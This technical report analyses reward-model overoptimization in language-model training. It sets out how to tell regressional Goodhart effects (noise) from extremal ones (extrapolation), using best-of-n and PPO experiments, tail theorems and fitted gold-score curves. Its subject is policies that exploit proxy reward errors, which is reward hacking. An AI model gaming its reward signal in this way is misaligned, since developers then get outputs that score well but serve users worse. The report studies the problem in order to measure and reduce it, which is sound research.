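# Separating regressional from extremal Goodhart effects in reward models: experimental designs and what they show

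## Reward models, optimization pressure and two kinds of Goodhart effect

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the response. Developers use reward models to improve language models because paying people to grade every output would be slow and expensive. The estimate is imperfect, so when a developer optimizes a language model hard against it, the responses tend to be worse than their scores suggest. Past some point, the responses can get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Researchers treat both failures as examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

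Optimizing against a reward model can yield disappointing quality for two commonly cited reasons. In the regressional Goodhart effect, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In the extremal effect, optimization reaches kinds of response that the reward model's training data hardly contained, where the score no longer tracks quality. The two effects need different fixes, and a plot of disappointing quality is not enough to tell which one is responsible.

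### From preference pairs to a score

The training data for a reward model are pairs. Each pair holds two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. To turn such labels into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge picks response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

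Here r̂ is the proxy score, a learned estimate of true quality. Two responses with equal scores have even odds of being preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this with about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even careful preference data contain considerable disagreement.

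Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding five to every score changes neither the predictions nor the choice between responses. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this case to point out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere does no harm. Only errors that differ between the responses competing for selection matter.

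### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simpler method is best-of-n. The developer draws n responses from the original language model, called the base policy, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself doesn't change. A larger n means more optimization pressure.

Reinforcement learning does change the model. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

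reward = r̂(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

In this formula x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, π₀ the base policy and β the strength of the penalty. On average the log term equals the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the base policy's. They said the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those on which they had trained the reward model. In giving the second reason, they already assumed the extremal effect.

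For best-of-n the divergence has a formula that needs no knowledge of the language model or the reward model. Rank every response the base policy could give by proxy score, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. One draw lands anywhere with equal probability. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so the log-ratio between the new density and the old one at u is log n + (n−1)·log u. Under the new density log u averages −1/n, which gives

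KL = log n − (n−1)/n

With n = 1,000, the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Papers often plot its square root, written d, on the horizontal axis; here d is about 2.4. The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching only about 10 nats at n = 60,000.

Many papers treat the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound. The derivation assumes that all the draws are different. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the most best-of-n can do is always pick the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is much smaller than 1. Long free-form answers can meet this condition, but short factual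 ones may not.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. Plots of true quality against proxy score look much more alike for the two methods. Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from policy changes that affect neither proxy score nor true quality.

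### The simulated judge

Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization with human judges. They trained policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the outputs with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and under the heaviest optimization the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

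Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human judgments, so most later work uses a substitute. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its output as the true reward, which they called the gold score, r. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized policies against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO and measured the gold score at every level of pressure. Typically, the proxy score keeps rising with pressure, while the gold score rises at first, peaks, and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas in d to these gold curves.

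The gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so the preference data contained no label noise (mistaken labels). The proxies still erred because they were smaller than the gold model and had learned from a finite number of comparisons. Any "noise" in these experiments must therefore mean something other than labelling errors.

The setup also cannot capture the gap between what labelers choose and what people really want. The gold and proxy models share an architecture, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to real judges.

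True quality need not peak and then fall as optimization pressure increases. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that for best-of-n and similar methods, under certain regularity conditions, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This allows a steady rise, a decline from the start, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a recovery.

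### Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories

The vocabulary comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The paper considers someone who has a true goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and who keeps the states in which M exceeds a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization breaks down the statistical relationship between M and G. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

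In the regressional case, the proxy M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. A response with a large M probably has a large G, but it probably also has a large error, so G is on average lower than M suggests. If quality and noise vary equally among the candidates, a response that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in quality. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

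Extremal Goodhart effects can occur because worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ greatly from the ordinary worlds in which people observed the proxy and the goal moving together. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these effects into two kinds. Under "model insufficiency", the relationship is the same everywhere, but the learned version is a simplification that fits only the observed range, as when someone fits a straight line to the flat part of a curve. Under "change in regime", the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance.

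The standard illustration for reward models is answer length. Gao and colleagues imagine preference data in which longer answers are always better. A reward model trained on such data extends the pattern without limit, and optimization then produces answers so long that further length no longer improves them. They had seen something similar in other experiments, where their optimized policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

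Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals who exploits someone's use of the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because they judged the models too weak to carry out such strategies.

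*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In principle, Bayesian reasoning handles the regressional effect well, because anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can compute how much to discount a high score. The extremal effect is harder to predict, because observations from the ordinary range may show no sign of it.

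*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses the terms differently. It calls a failure regressional when the correlation between proxy and goal degrades under optimization pressure, and extremal when more optimization makes the true outcome worse. These definitions classify failures by their results, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant classify them by cause. Only definitions by cause leave experiments something to find out, because under the others the observed result already determines the label. An older forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the regressional effect is too general to deserve Goodhart's name. That may well be right historically, but it doesn't affect the measurements.

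### Why a causal effect can pass for a regressional one

In the answer-length example, length might instead correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. The reward model learns to reward length, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning can raise its proxy score by padding answers without adding information. Only part of the gain in proxy score then comes with real improvement, so the average gold score rises by less than the average proxy score.

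Noise produces the same curve. In both cases, some of the optimization increases a part of the score that does not raise quality, and the curve shows only how much optimization was wasted. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the causal effect as a generalization of the regressional one and expect the two to behave alike in their experiments.

Best-of-n separates the two effects more cleanly than reinforcement learning because it only selects among responses the base policy wrote. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that selecting on the basis of a mistaken causal model, without intervening, produces regressional or extremal effects but never causal ones. If the long answers among the base policy's samples are the informative ones, then choosing long answers also chooses informative ones, whereas reinforcement learning can break the link between length and informativeness.

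### What "noise" and "outside the data" mean

A trained reward model is a deterministic function, so it gives the same prompt and response the same score every time. The error in that score is fixed for each response and becomes random only when the responses are drawn at random. Calling the error noise is therefore a claim about a particular distribution, such as the base policy's outputs. It means that among responses drawn from that distribution, the size of the error is statistically unrelated to quality.

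The same error can behave as noise under one distribution but not under another. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues were biased toward longer summaries. When human editors had improved a summary by shortening it, the largest model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three quarters of the time. For edits that lengthened the summary, the model and the judges agreed closely. Such a bias behaves as noise in samples where length happens to be unrelated to quality, but it becomes correlated with worse answers once a policy has learned to pad.

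The second ambiguity is in the phrase "outside the support of the training data", which often appears in descriptions of the extremal effect. Read literally, it almost never applies. As Wahi notes, a typical language model gives positive probability to every finite string it is allowed to produce, and best-of-n can only return strings that the base policy has produced. Responses differ in coverage, meaning how densely the preference data sample a given kind of response.

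*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a base policy produces three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively.

| Response | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
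| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks excellent under the base policy, where score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, but the worst response has the top score. With these numbers, best-of-n sampling raises expected quality from 0.74 at n = 1 to 0.84 at n = 4, but by n = 100 it has dropped to 0.47 because a hundred draws almost always include this rare response.

Whether an error counts as extrapolation depends on the size of the dataset and the capacity of the model as well as on the response. If the preference pairs come from this base policy, about 4% of them include the third response. A set of 100 comparisons would contain around four such pairs, far too few to correct the mistake if labels are at all unreliable. A set of 90,000 would contain about 3,600, and a flexible enough reward model should then score the response correctly.

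It also follows that distance from the base policy is weak evidence for an extremal effect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual account, in which the proxy tracks quality early in training and breaks down in out-of-distribution regions. That is plausible as a default, but Wahi objects that a proxy can already be badly wrong close to the base policy, and that optimization may do its damage by concentrating probability on an error that was there from the start. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that a tiny, well-aimed change in the policy can alter behaviour a great deal while barely increasing the KL divergence. To establish an extremal effect, an experimenter has to show that the errors are larger or more one-sided where coverage is thin.

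### What hangs on the distinction

If the error is simple noise, the top-scoring response is still the best bet, and stopping early gives up real gains. The sensible remedies are to discount the expected gain and to reduce the error with better or more labels. If the error comes from extrapolation, a uniform discount is useless, because it leaves the ranking unchanged and the same bad response wins. The remedies are then to stop earlier or to collect new comparisons on the responses that the optimized policy produces. Gao and colleagues worked out what their fitted formula implies for repeated rounds of such collection, assuming that its coefficients stay constant from round to round and that the distances d add up. Under those assumptions, fresh data recovers part of the loss they attribute to extremal effects but none of the loss they attribute to noise. Ordinary evaluations, such as the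 held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks recommended in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), are good practice, but they don't show a developer who finds a shortfall whether to relabel the old responses or gather new ones.

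## What each mechanism predicts for the gold-score curve

In the regressional case, the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error z that is independent of it:

r̂ = r + z

Normally distributed noise always produces a rising gold curve, but some other kinds of independent noise produce a decline, so a decline alone does not establish extrapolation. However, independent noise can never push average quality below that of the base policy.

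In the examples below, the base policy's average gold score is 0 unless stated otherwise, so a positive score means improvement. "Derived here" marks calculations not taken from a published source.

### Normal noise gives a straight line

Suppose that gold scores and noise both follow normal distributions with mean 0, and call their variances Var(r) and Var(z). Consider all the responses whose proxy score is some number c. Among them, the density of the gold score r is proportional to

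exp(−r² / 2Var(r)) × exp(−(c − r)² / 2Var(z))

The first factor is large for responses of ordinary quality, and the second is large for responses whose gold score is close to c. Multiplying them and completing the square gives another normal curve, whose mean lies between 0 and c:

E[r | r̂ = c] = c × Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(z))

The fraction on the right is the gold-on-proxy slope. It does not depend on c, so each extra point of proxy score brings the same extra amount of gold, however hard the selection. Gao and colleagues prove this in an appendix and extend it to noise of any shape, provided that the gold scores are normal and the noise stays within a narrow band. For narrow noise the average gold score at c is approximately

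c + Var(z) × (slope of the log-density of gold at c)

The correction is negative when c is above average because more responses have gold scores just below c than just above it. Noise therefore raises more responses to c than it lowers to c.

Gao and colleagues conclude that if regressional Goodhart were the only Goodhart effect, the gold score would always increase with the proxy score. Their gold scores fell at high proxy scores, so they inferred that either the noise did not meet their assumptions or another Goodhart effect was present. Their proof does not rule out either explanation, but they judged extremal effects to be the main cause.

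Under best-of-n, the winning response's average gold score equals the slope times its average proxy score. If gold and noise both have variance 1, the slope is 1/2 and the proxy has a standard deviation of √2. The best of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response has an average proxy score of 4.58 and an average gold score of 2.29.

The line is also nearly straight when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence (derived here). The expected maximum of n standard normal draws is 1.28 times d at n = 2 and 1.35 times d at n = 60,000, so the winner's average proxy and gold scores both grow almost in proportion to d.

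### From pairwise accuracy to the slope

Developers rarely know the variance of the noise, but they often know a reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it ranks two responses correctly. Under normal noise, this accuracy determines the slope. Accuracy can be written as an integral that depends on the two variances, and the integral has a simple closed form (derived here). Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave the integral in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* but solved it numerically because they judged it too complex to solve analytically.

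For two randomly drawn responses to the same prompt, the difference in gold scores is √(2Var(r)) times a standard normal variable a, and the difference in errors is √(2Var(z)) times an independent standard normal variable b. The reward model misorders the pair when the error difference has the opposite sign to the gold difference and is larger in magnitude.

Now plot each pair as a point (a, b) in the plane. The cloud of points looks the same in every direction, so the probability of landing in a wedge with its tip at the origin is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. The misordered pairs fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle θ for which tan θ = √(Var(z) / Var(r)). Accuracy is therefore 1 − θ/π. Because the slope equals cos²θ,

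slope = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

A reward model with 75% accuracy has a slope of sin²(45°) = 1/2, so half of the gain in proxy score is real.

| Pairwise accuracy | Gold-on-proxy slope | Noise variance ÷ gold variance | Gold gain as share of a perfect reward model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 9.5 | 31% |
| 65% | 0.21 | 3.9 | 45% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 1.9 | 59% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 71% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.53 | 81% |
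| 85% | 0.79 | 0.26 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.11 | 95% |

The last column is the square root of the slope. It gives the gold gain from best-of-n on the noisy proxy as a fraction of the gain from best-of-n on the gold score, at the same n. At 60% accuracy, only a tenth of the apparent gain is real, but the developer still gets almost a third of the gain that perfect selection would bring. Halving every proxy score doubles the slope but doesn't change this fraction, because best-of-n still picks the same responses.

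The formula requires accuracy measured on random pairs of base-policy responses to the same prompt and scored against their true order. Benchmarks that pair a good answer with a deliberately bad one give higher accuracy, and human labels that are often wrong give lower accuracy.

Wen and colleagues checked the prediction on real networks. They trained ten reward models with 8 billion parameters on the same preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, and ran best-of-n with n up to 1,280. Accuracy predicted the result fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but some pairs of models lay far from the predicted curve. The gold score hardly dropped for any proxy when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold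 model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, although accuracies were similar.

Wen and colleagues take the first result as a sign that regressional effects dominated there and the second as a sign of more complex effects. The first result supports their reading a little less than they suggest, because normally distributed noise predicts that the gold score keeps rising, not just that it doesn't drop. The setup also makes independent noise unlikely. They built the datasets so that the flipped labels overlapped, and a set with 5% flipped and a set with 15% flipped disagreed on only 10% of the pairs. The gold model and its proxies therefore learned some of the same mistakes.

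### Which noise guarantees a rising curve

The gold-score curve rises whenever the noise density is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never bends upward. Normal, uniform, logistic and double-exponential noise all qualify, and the gold scores can have any distribution.

The following argument is derived here. A response with gold score r gets a proxy score of c if its noise is c − r, and a higher proxy score of c′ if its noise is c′ − r. The ratio f(c′ − r) / f(c − r), where f is the noise density, is the likelihood that such a response scores c′ relative to c. If f is log-concave, this ratio never decreases as r increases. Moving from c to c′ therefore shifts weight toward responses with higher gold scores, so the average gold score cannot fall. Increasing n only shifts the winner's proxy score upward, so the average gold score under best-of-n cannot fall either.

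*Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), a review, presents a related theorem that the statistician Bradley Efron proved in 1965. If two independent variables are both log-concave, the average of any function that increases in each of them also increases with their sum. This conclusion is stronger, but it requires the gold scores as well as the noise to be log-concave. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) shows that neither log-concavity nor independence is necessary, by constructing pairs of variables that have the property without either.

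If the noise is not log-concave, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the noise has thin tails. Suppose gold scores are standard normal and the reward model is exactly right about 99% of responses, but the other 1%, chosen without regard to quality, receive a bonus of 5 points, perhaps because they contain some stock phrase (derived here). With few draws, the winner is usually a good response without the bonus. With about a hundred draws, typically one response has the bonus, and it wins whatever its quality. With thousands of draws, many responses have the bonus and the best of them wins. The winner's average gold score is about 1.4 at n = 10, 1.1 at n = 100, 1.5 at n = 1,000 and 3.1 at n = 60,000. An experimenter who stopped at a few hundred draws would see the gold score clearly rise and then fall, and might well attribute the fall to extrapolation.

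Log-concave noise can also flatten the curve without turning it downward. If gold is standard normal and the noise is double-exponential with variance 1, then at very high proxy scores each extra point of noise lowers the probability by a constant factor, while each extra point of gold lowers it by a growing factor. Average gold therefore levels off at √2, or about 1.41 (derived here). With normal noise of the same variance, average gold passes 1.41 before n reaches 100 and keeps rising.

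### Independent noise cannot push gold below the base policy's average

Best-of-n gives a response more weight the higher its proxy score. If we group the base policy's responses by noise, every group has the same average gold score as the base policy, because noise is independent of quality. Within a group, responses with higher gold scores also have higher proxy scores and get more weight, so selection either raises the group's average gold score or leaves it unchanged. Best-of-n may heavily favour the groups with large noise, but the overall average gold score still can't fall below the base policy's, because no group's average does.

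*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a forum post, proves the result for an optimizer that keeps every response above a proxy threshold. This report extends it to best-of-n and any other method whose weights increase with the proxy score. The noise can have any shape as long as it is independent, and gold must have a finite mean. The result concerns the average over many prompts, so an experimenter needs enough samples to distinguish a true dip below the baseline from sampling error.

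Gold holds up even better under optimization with a KL penalty. The policy that maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* writes the reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature, so the exponential contains both. If the two are independent, the exponential splits into a quality factor and a noise factor, and the noise factor cancels out when one computes average quality (derived here). At a given β, independent noise therefore adds KL divergence without changing gold. Gold rises steadily as β shrinks, even with the 5-point bonus that produces a hump under best-of-n.

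The cancellation requires the average of exp(z/β) to be finite. It is finite at every β for normal noise, only at large enough β for noise with exponential tails, and at no β for heavy-tailed noise.

### Heavy-tailed noise: up, then back to the start

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail decays more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove six theorems about how heavy-tailed noise affects optimization, three of which concern how far a policy can raise the proxy score under a small limit on KL divergence.

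By Theorem 1, if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some distribution has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. The construction raises the total probability of scores above a very high threshold t to c/t. Since those scores all exceed t, the average rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. For heavy tails, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

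When scores are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence from the original distribution can raise the average score a lot, as a numerical example shows (derived here). Suppose the probability that a score exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, which gives an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% increases the average by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 gives about the same increase with only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require 112 nats.

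By contrast, Theorem 2 shows that with light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average score. Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models, which generate text one token at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. Together, the theorems imply that when quality is light-tailed and the reward model's errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policy has a very high proxy score but almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no higher quality. The theorems show that such policies exist but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training.

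The other three theorems assume that noise and gold are independent. In Theorem 4, if both have light tails and gold has no upper bound, average gold grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a threshold on the proxy score. In Theorem 5, if the noise is heavy-tailed and gold has a sufficiently lighter tail, average gold returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. In Theorem 6, if the noise has a tail thinner than any exponential, average gold grows without bound as the threshold rises, for any gold distribution with a finite mean and no upper bound.

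The difference between Theorems 5 and 6 comes down to one ratio. Conditioning on a proxy score above t favours a response with gold score v over one with gold score 0 by the factor

P(z > t − v) / P(z > t)

With standard normal noise and t = 5, a response with v = 2 is favoured over one with v = 0 by a factor of about 4,700. With the 1/x³ tail and t = 100, the factor is only 1.06, and it shrinks toward 1 as t grows (derived here). Strong selection on a heavy-tailed proxy therefore barely favours good responses over ordinary ones.

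*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post that introduces the same mathematics, explains the intuition in terms of rarity. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of outcomes at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. Extreme errors are so rare that a high total most likely comes from moderate amounts of both error and quality. With heavy-tailed error, each further unit of error lowers the probability by a smaller factor than the last, and a high total most likely comes from one enormous error on an otherwise ordinary response.

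Gold can still rise before it falls back to its baseline, because mild selection mostly acts on the middle of the distribution, where the tails matter little. Kwa and colleagues simulated this with best-of-n, taking n up to 65,536 and averaging over 100 trials. Gold had twice the standard deviation of the noise, except with Lévy noise, which has infinite variance. With normal noise, average gold rose throughout. With heavy-tailed noise (Student t or lognormal), it rose and then began to decline between n = 100 and n = 1,000 in five of six cases, and peaked far later in the sixth. With Lévy noise, it never rose noticeably above the baseline.

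A hump in the gold curve does not by itself establish an extrapolation failure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign regime, in which the gold score has the heavier tail and optimization stays useful, a weak regime, in which further optimization achieves nothing, and a strong regime, in which further optimization lowers the expected gold score relative to milder selection. If the error is independent of the gold score, even the strong regime cannot bring the expected gold score below its average under no selection, a limit the literature often leaves out when describing the decline.

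Kwa and colleagues found that the open reward models they sampled were consistent with light tails. Since Theorem 4 rules out overoptimization when light-tailed error is independent of quality, they attribute the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments to dependence between error and quality. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. The bonus example somewhat weakens the inference to dependence, because light-tailed independent noise can also produce a temporary decline under best-of-n.

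### Errors that depend on the response

The extremal effect breaks the assumption that the noise is independent. A reviewer commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* raises this objection to the whole noise model. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike replicas than people. The reviewer does not expect such an error to behave like independent noise.

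A toy reward shows what such an error does to the curve (derived here). Let the proxy be a single feature f, standard normal under the base policy, and let the gold score be

r = f − 0.3(f² − 1)

More of the feature is better up to f = 1.67 and worse beyond that. Only 5% of base-policy responses lie beyond the turning point, so a reward model that was trained on few such responses, or that can only fit a straight line, would learn to reward f without limit. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The next table compares this curved reward with the noisy reward from earlier, in which gold and noise are normal with variance 1.

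| n | KL (nats) | d | Average gold, noisy reward | Average gold, curved reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.0 | −0.9 |

At n = 10 the two rewards are almost indistinguishable. The curved reward's gold score peaks at about 1.04 near n = 16, then declines, and drops below the baseline at roughly n = 3,500. Gao and colleagues' larger experiment, with n = 60,000, would show the negative values, while a study that stopped at n = 1,000 would show only the rise and part of the decline.

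To compute the entries for the curved reward, write m for the average winning value of f and v for its variance. Average gold is then m − 0.3(m² + v − 1). Since m is close to 1.3d, the first term grows in proportion to d and the squared term in proportion to d². The result has the form

αd − βd²

which is the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n gold curves. With α = 1.55 and β = 0.58, it stays within 0.03 of the exact values at every n in the table and also at small n. The quadratic term has a simple source. If average gold bends downward as a function of the proxy score, then average gold bends downward as a function of d. The formula only records the bend, and independent noise with a plateau or a hump bends downward as well, so a positive β does not identify the mechanism.

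Pairwise accuracy doesn't predict the gold-score curve either. With the curved reward, the proxy orders two responses correctly whenever their f values add up to less than 3.33, which happens for 99.1% of random pairs. Putting 99.1% into the formula for normal noise gives a slope above 0.999, which would mean that almost all of the proxy gain carries over to the gold score. But the response with the highest proxy score among 60,000 draws has a lower gold score than an average response. With the noisy reward, which has an accuracy of only 75%, the gold score keeps rising as n increases.

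Dependence between the error and the gold score can do the same damage even if the error averages zero at every gold score. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs such a case, in which conditioning on an increasingly high proxy score sends the average gold score toward minus infinity. The errors on bad responses are enormous in both directions, so half of these responses receive extremely high proxy scores, while the other half receive extremely low ones and are never selected.

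A simpler version can be worked out numerically (derived here). Suppose 99% of responses have standard normal gold scores and perfectly accurate proxy scores. The remaining 1% are garbage with a gold score of −5, and the proxy's error on them is +15 or −15 with equal odds. The base policy's average gold score is −0.05. Half of the garbage gets a proxy score of 10, above anything else the policy is likely to write. The average gold score under best-of-n is 1.2 at n = 10, −0.5 at n = 100 and −4.9 at n = 1,000. One can describe this same curve as an extremal failure, because garbage is rare in the preference data, or as the result of noise whose size depends on quality.

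Dependent noise can also flatten the curve. Kwa and colleagues describe a case with standard normal gold in which the error is normal with variance 4 when gold is within one point of the average, and zero otherwise. They state that average gold returns to 0 under strong selection. The limit is instead 1 (derived here), because within that range the responses with the highest gold are the most likely to reach a very high score. The gain in gold therefore still levels off at one point, whereas with independent normal noise it would grow without limit as selection strengthens.

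Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the independence assumption and find that when both the goal and the discrepancy have light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which overoptimization occurs. The light-tailed result cannot hold for every kind of dependence, because in the garbage example the errors never exceed 15 points and the gold score still collapses. It presumably requires restrictions on how the goal and discrepancy depend on each other, and it is unclear whether the errors of trained reward models satisfy them.

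### Curve shapes and the mechanisms behind them

Three of the four common shapes can come from either mechanism. A rising line may only mean that the experiment stopped before the peak, as with the curved reward at n = 10. A plateau can come from noise with exponential tails, from a feature such as length that stops improving answers beyond some point, or from too few training comparisons. A hump that returns to the baseline is characteristic of heavy-tailed noise, but a curve that would go on to fall below the baseline looks similar if the experiment stops as it reaches the baseline.

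The gold-score curve rules out a mechanism only if it falls below the base policy's average, which independent noise cannot cause. Such a fall shows that the reward model's error depends on the response, but not that the preference data lacked responses like those selected. Seeing the fall may also require a very large n.

| Gold curve as optimization increases | Can independent noise produce it? | Can extrapolation error produce it? | Shared? |
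|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Yes, always with normal noise and gold | Yes, before the peak | Yes |
| Plateau above the baseline | Yes, for example with double-exponential noise and normal gold | Yes, if the rewarded feature stops mattering | Yes |
| Hump back to the baseline | Yes, if the noise is heavy-tailed and gold has a sufficiently lighter tail | Yes, in passing, or if the top-scoring responses are of average quality | Yes |
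| Fall below the baseline | No, whatever the shape of the noise | Yes | No, although noise that is larger on bad responses can also produce it |

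## Fitting curves of gold score against optimization pressure

Gao and colleagues fit a formula with two coefficients, α and β, to each of their gold-score curves. They took α to reflect noise and β to reflect mostly extrapolation. If they were right, a developer could separate the two Goodhart effects by fitting a single curve. The formulas fit well and predicted new data, but noise, extrapolation and some incidental features of the experiment can change both coefficients.

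### The experiment

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written demonstrations to make the initial policies, and used ordinary written instructions as prompts. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for validation. In the main runs, they held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied only the size of the proxy. They dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters that did little better than chance. They also tried sampling each label from the gold model's probabilities, but stopped because the results were noisier.

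After the runs, they put the scores on a common scale. They shifted each model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They then multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought its predicted preferences closest to the gold model's probabilities.

The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a muddled definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

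### Two formulas and an advance prediction

For best-of-n, the average gold score R at distance d from the base policy follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying candidates on all their curves rather than deriving them from a model of the error. They point out an obvious flaw in the second form, its infinite slope at d = 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting form extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power of d, which needs a third coefficient, and the best exponents were so small that the power behaved almost like a logarithm.

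Two coefficients, α and β, determine each curve. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β, and returns to zero at d = α/β. The caption to the paper's plot of peak gold scores gives α/2β, which is the peak's distance, not its height. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β).

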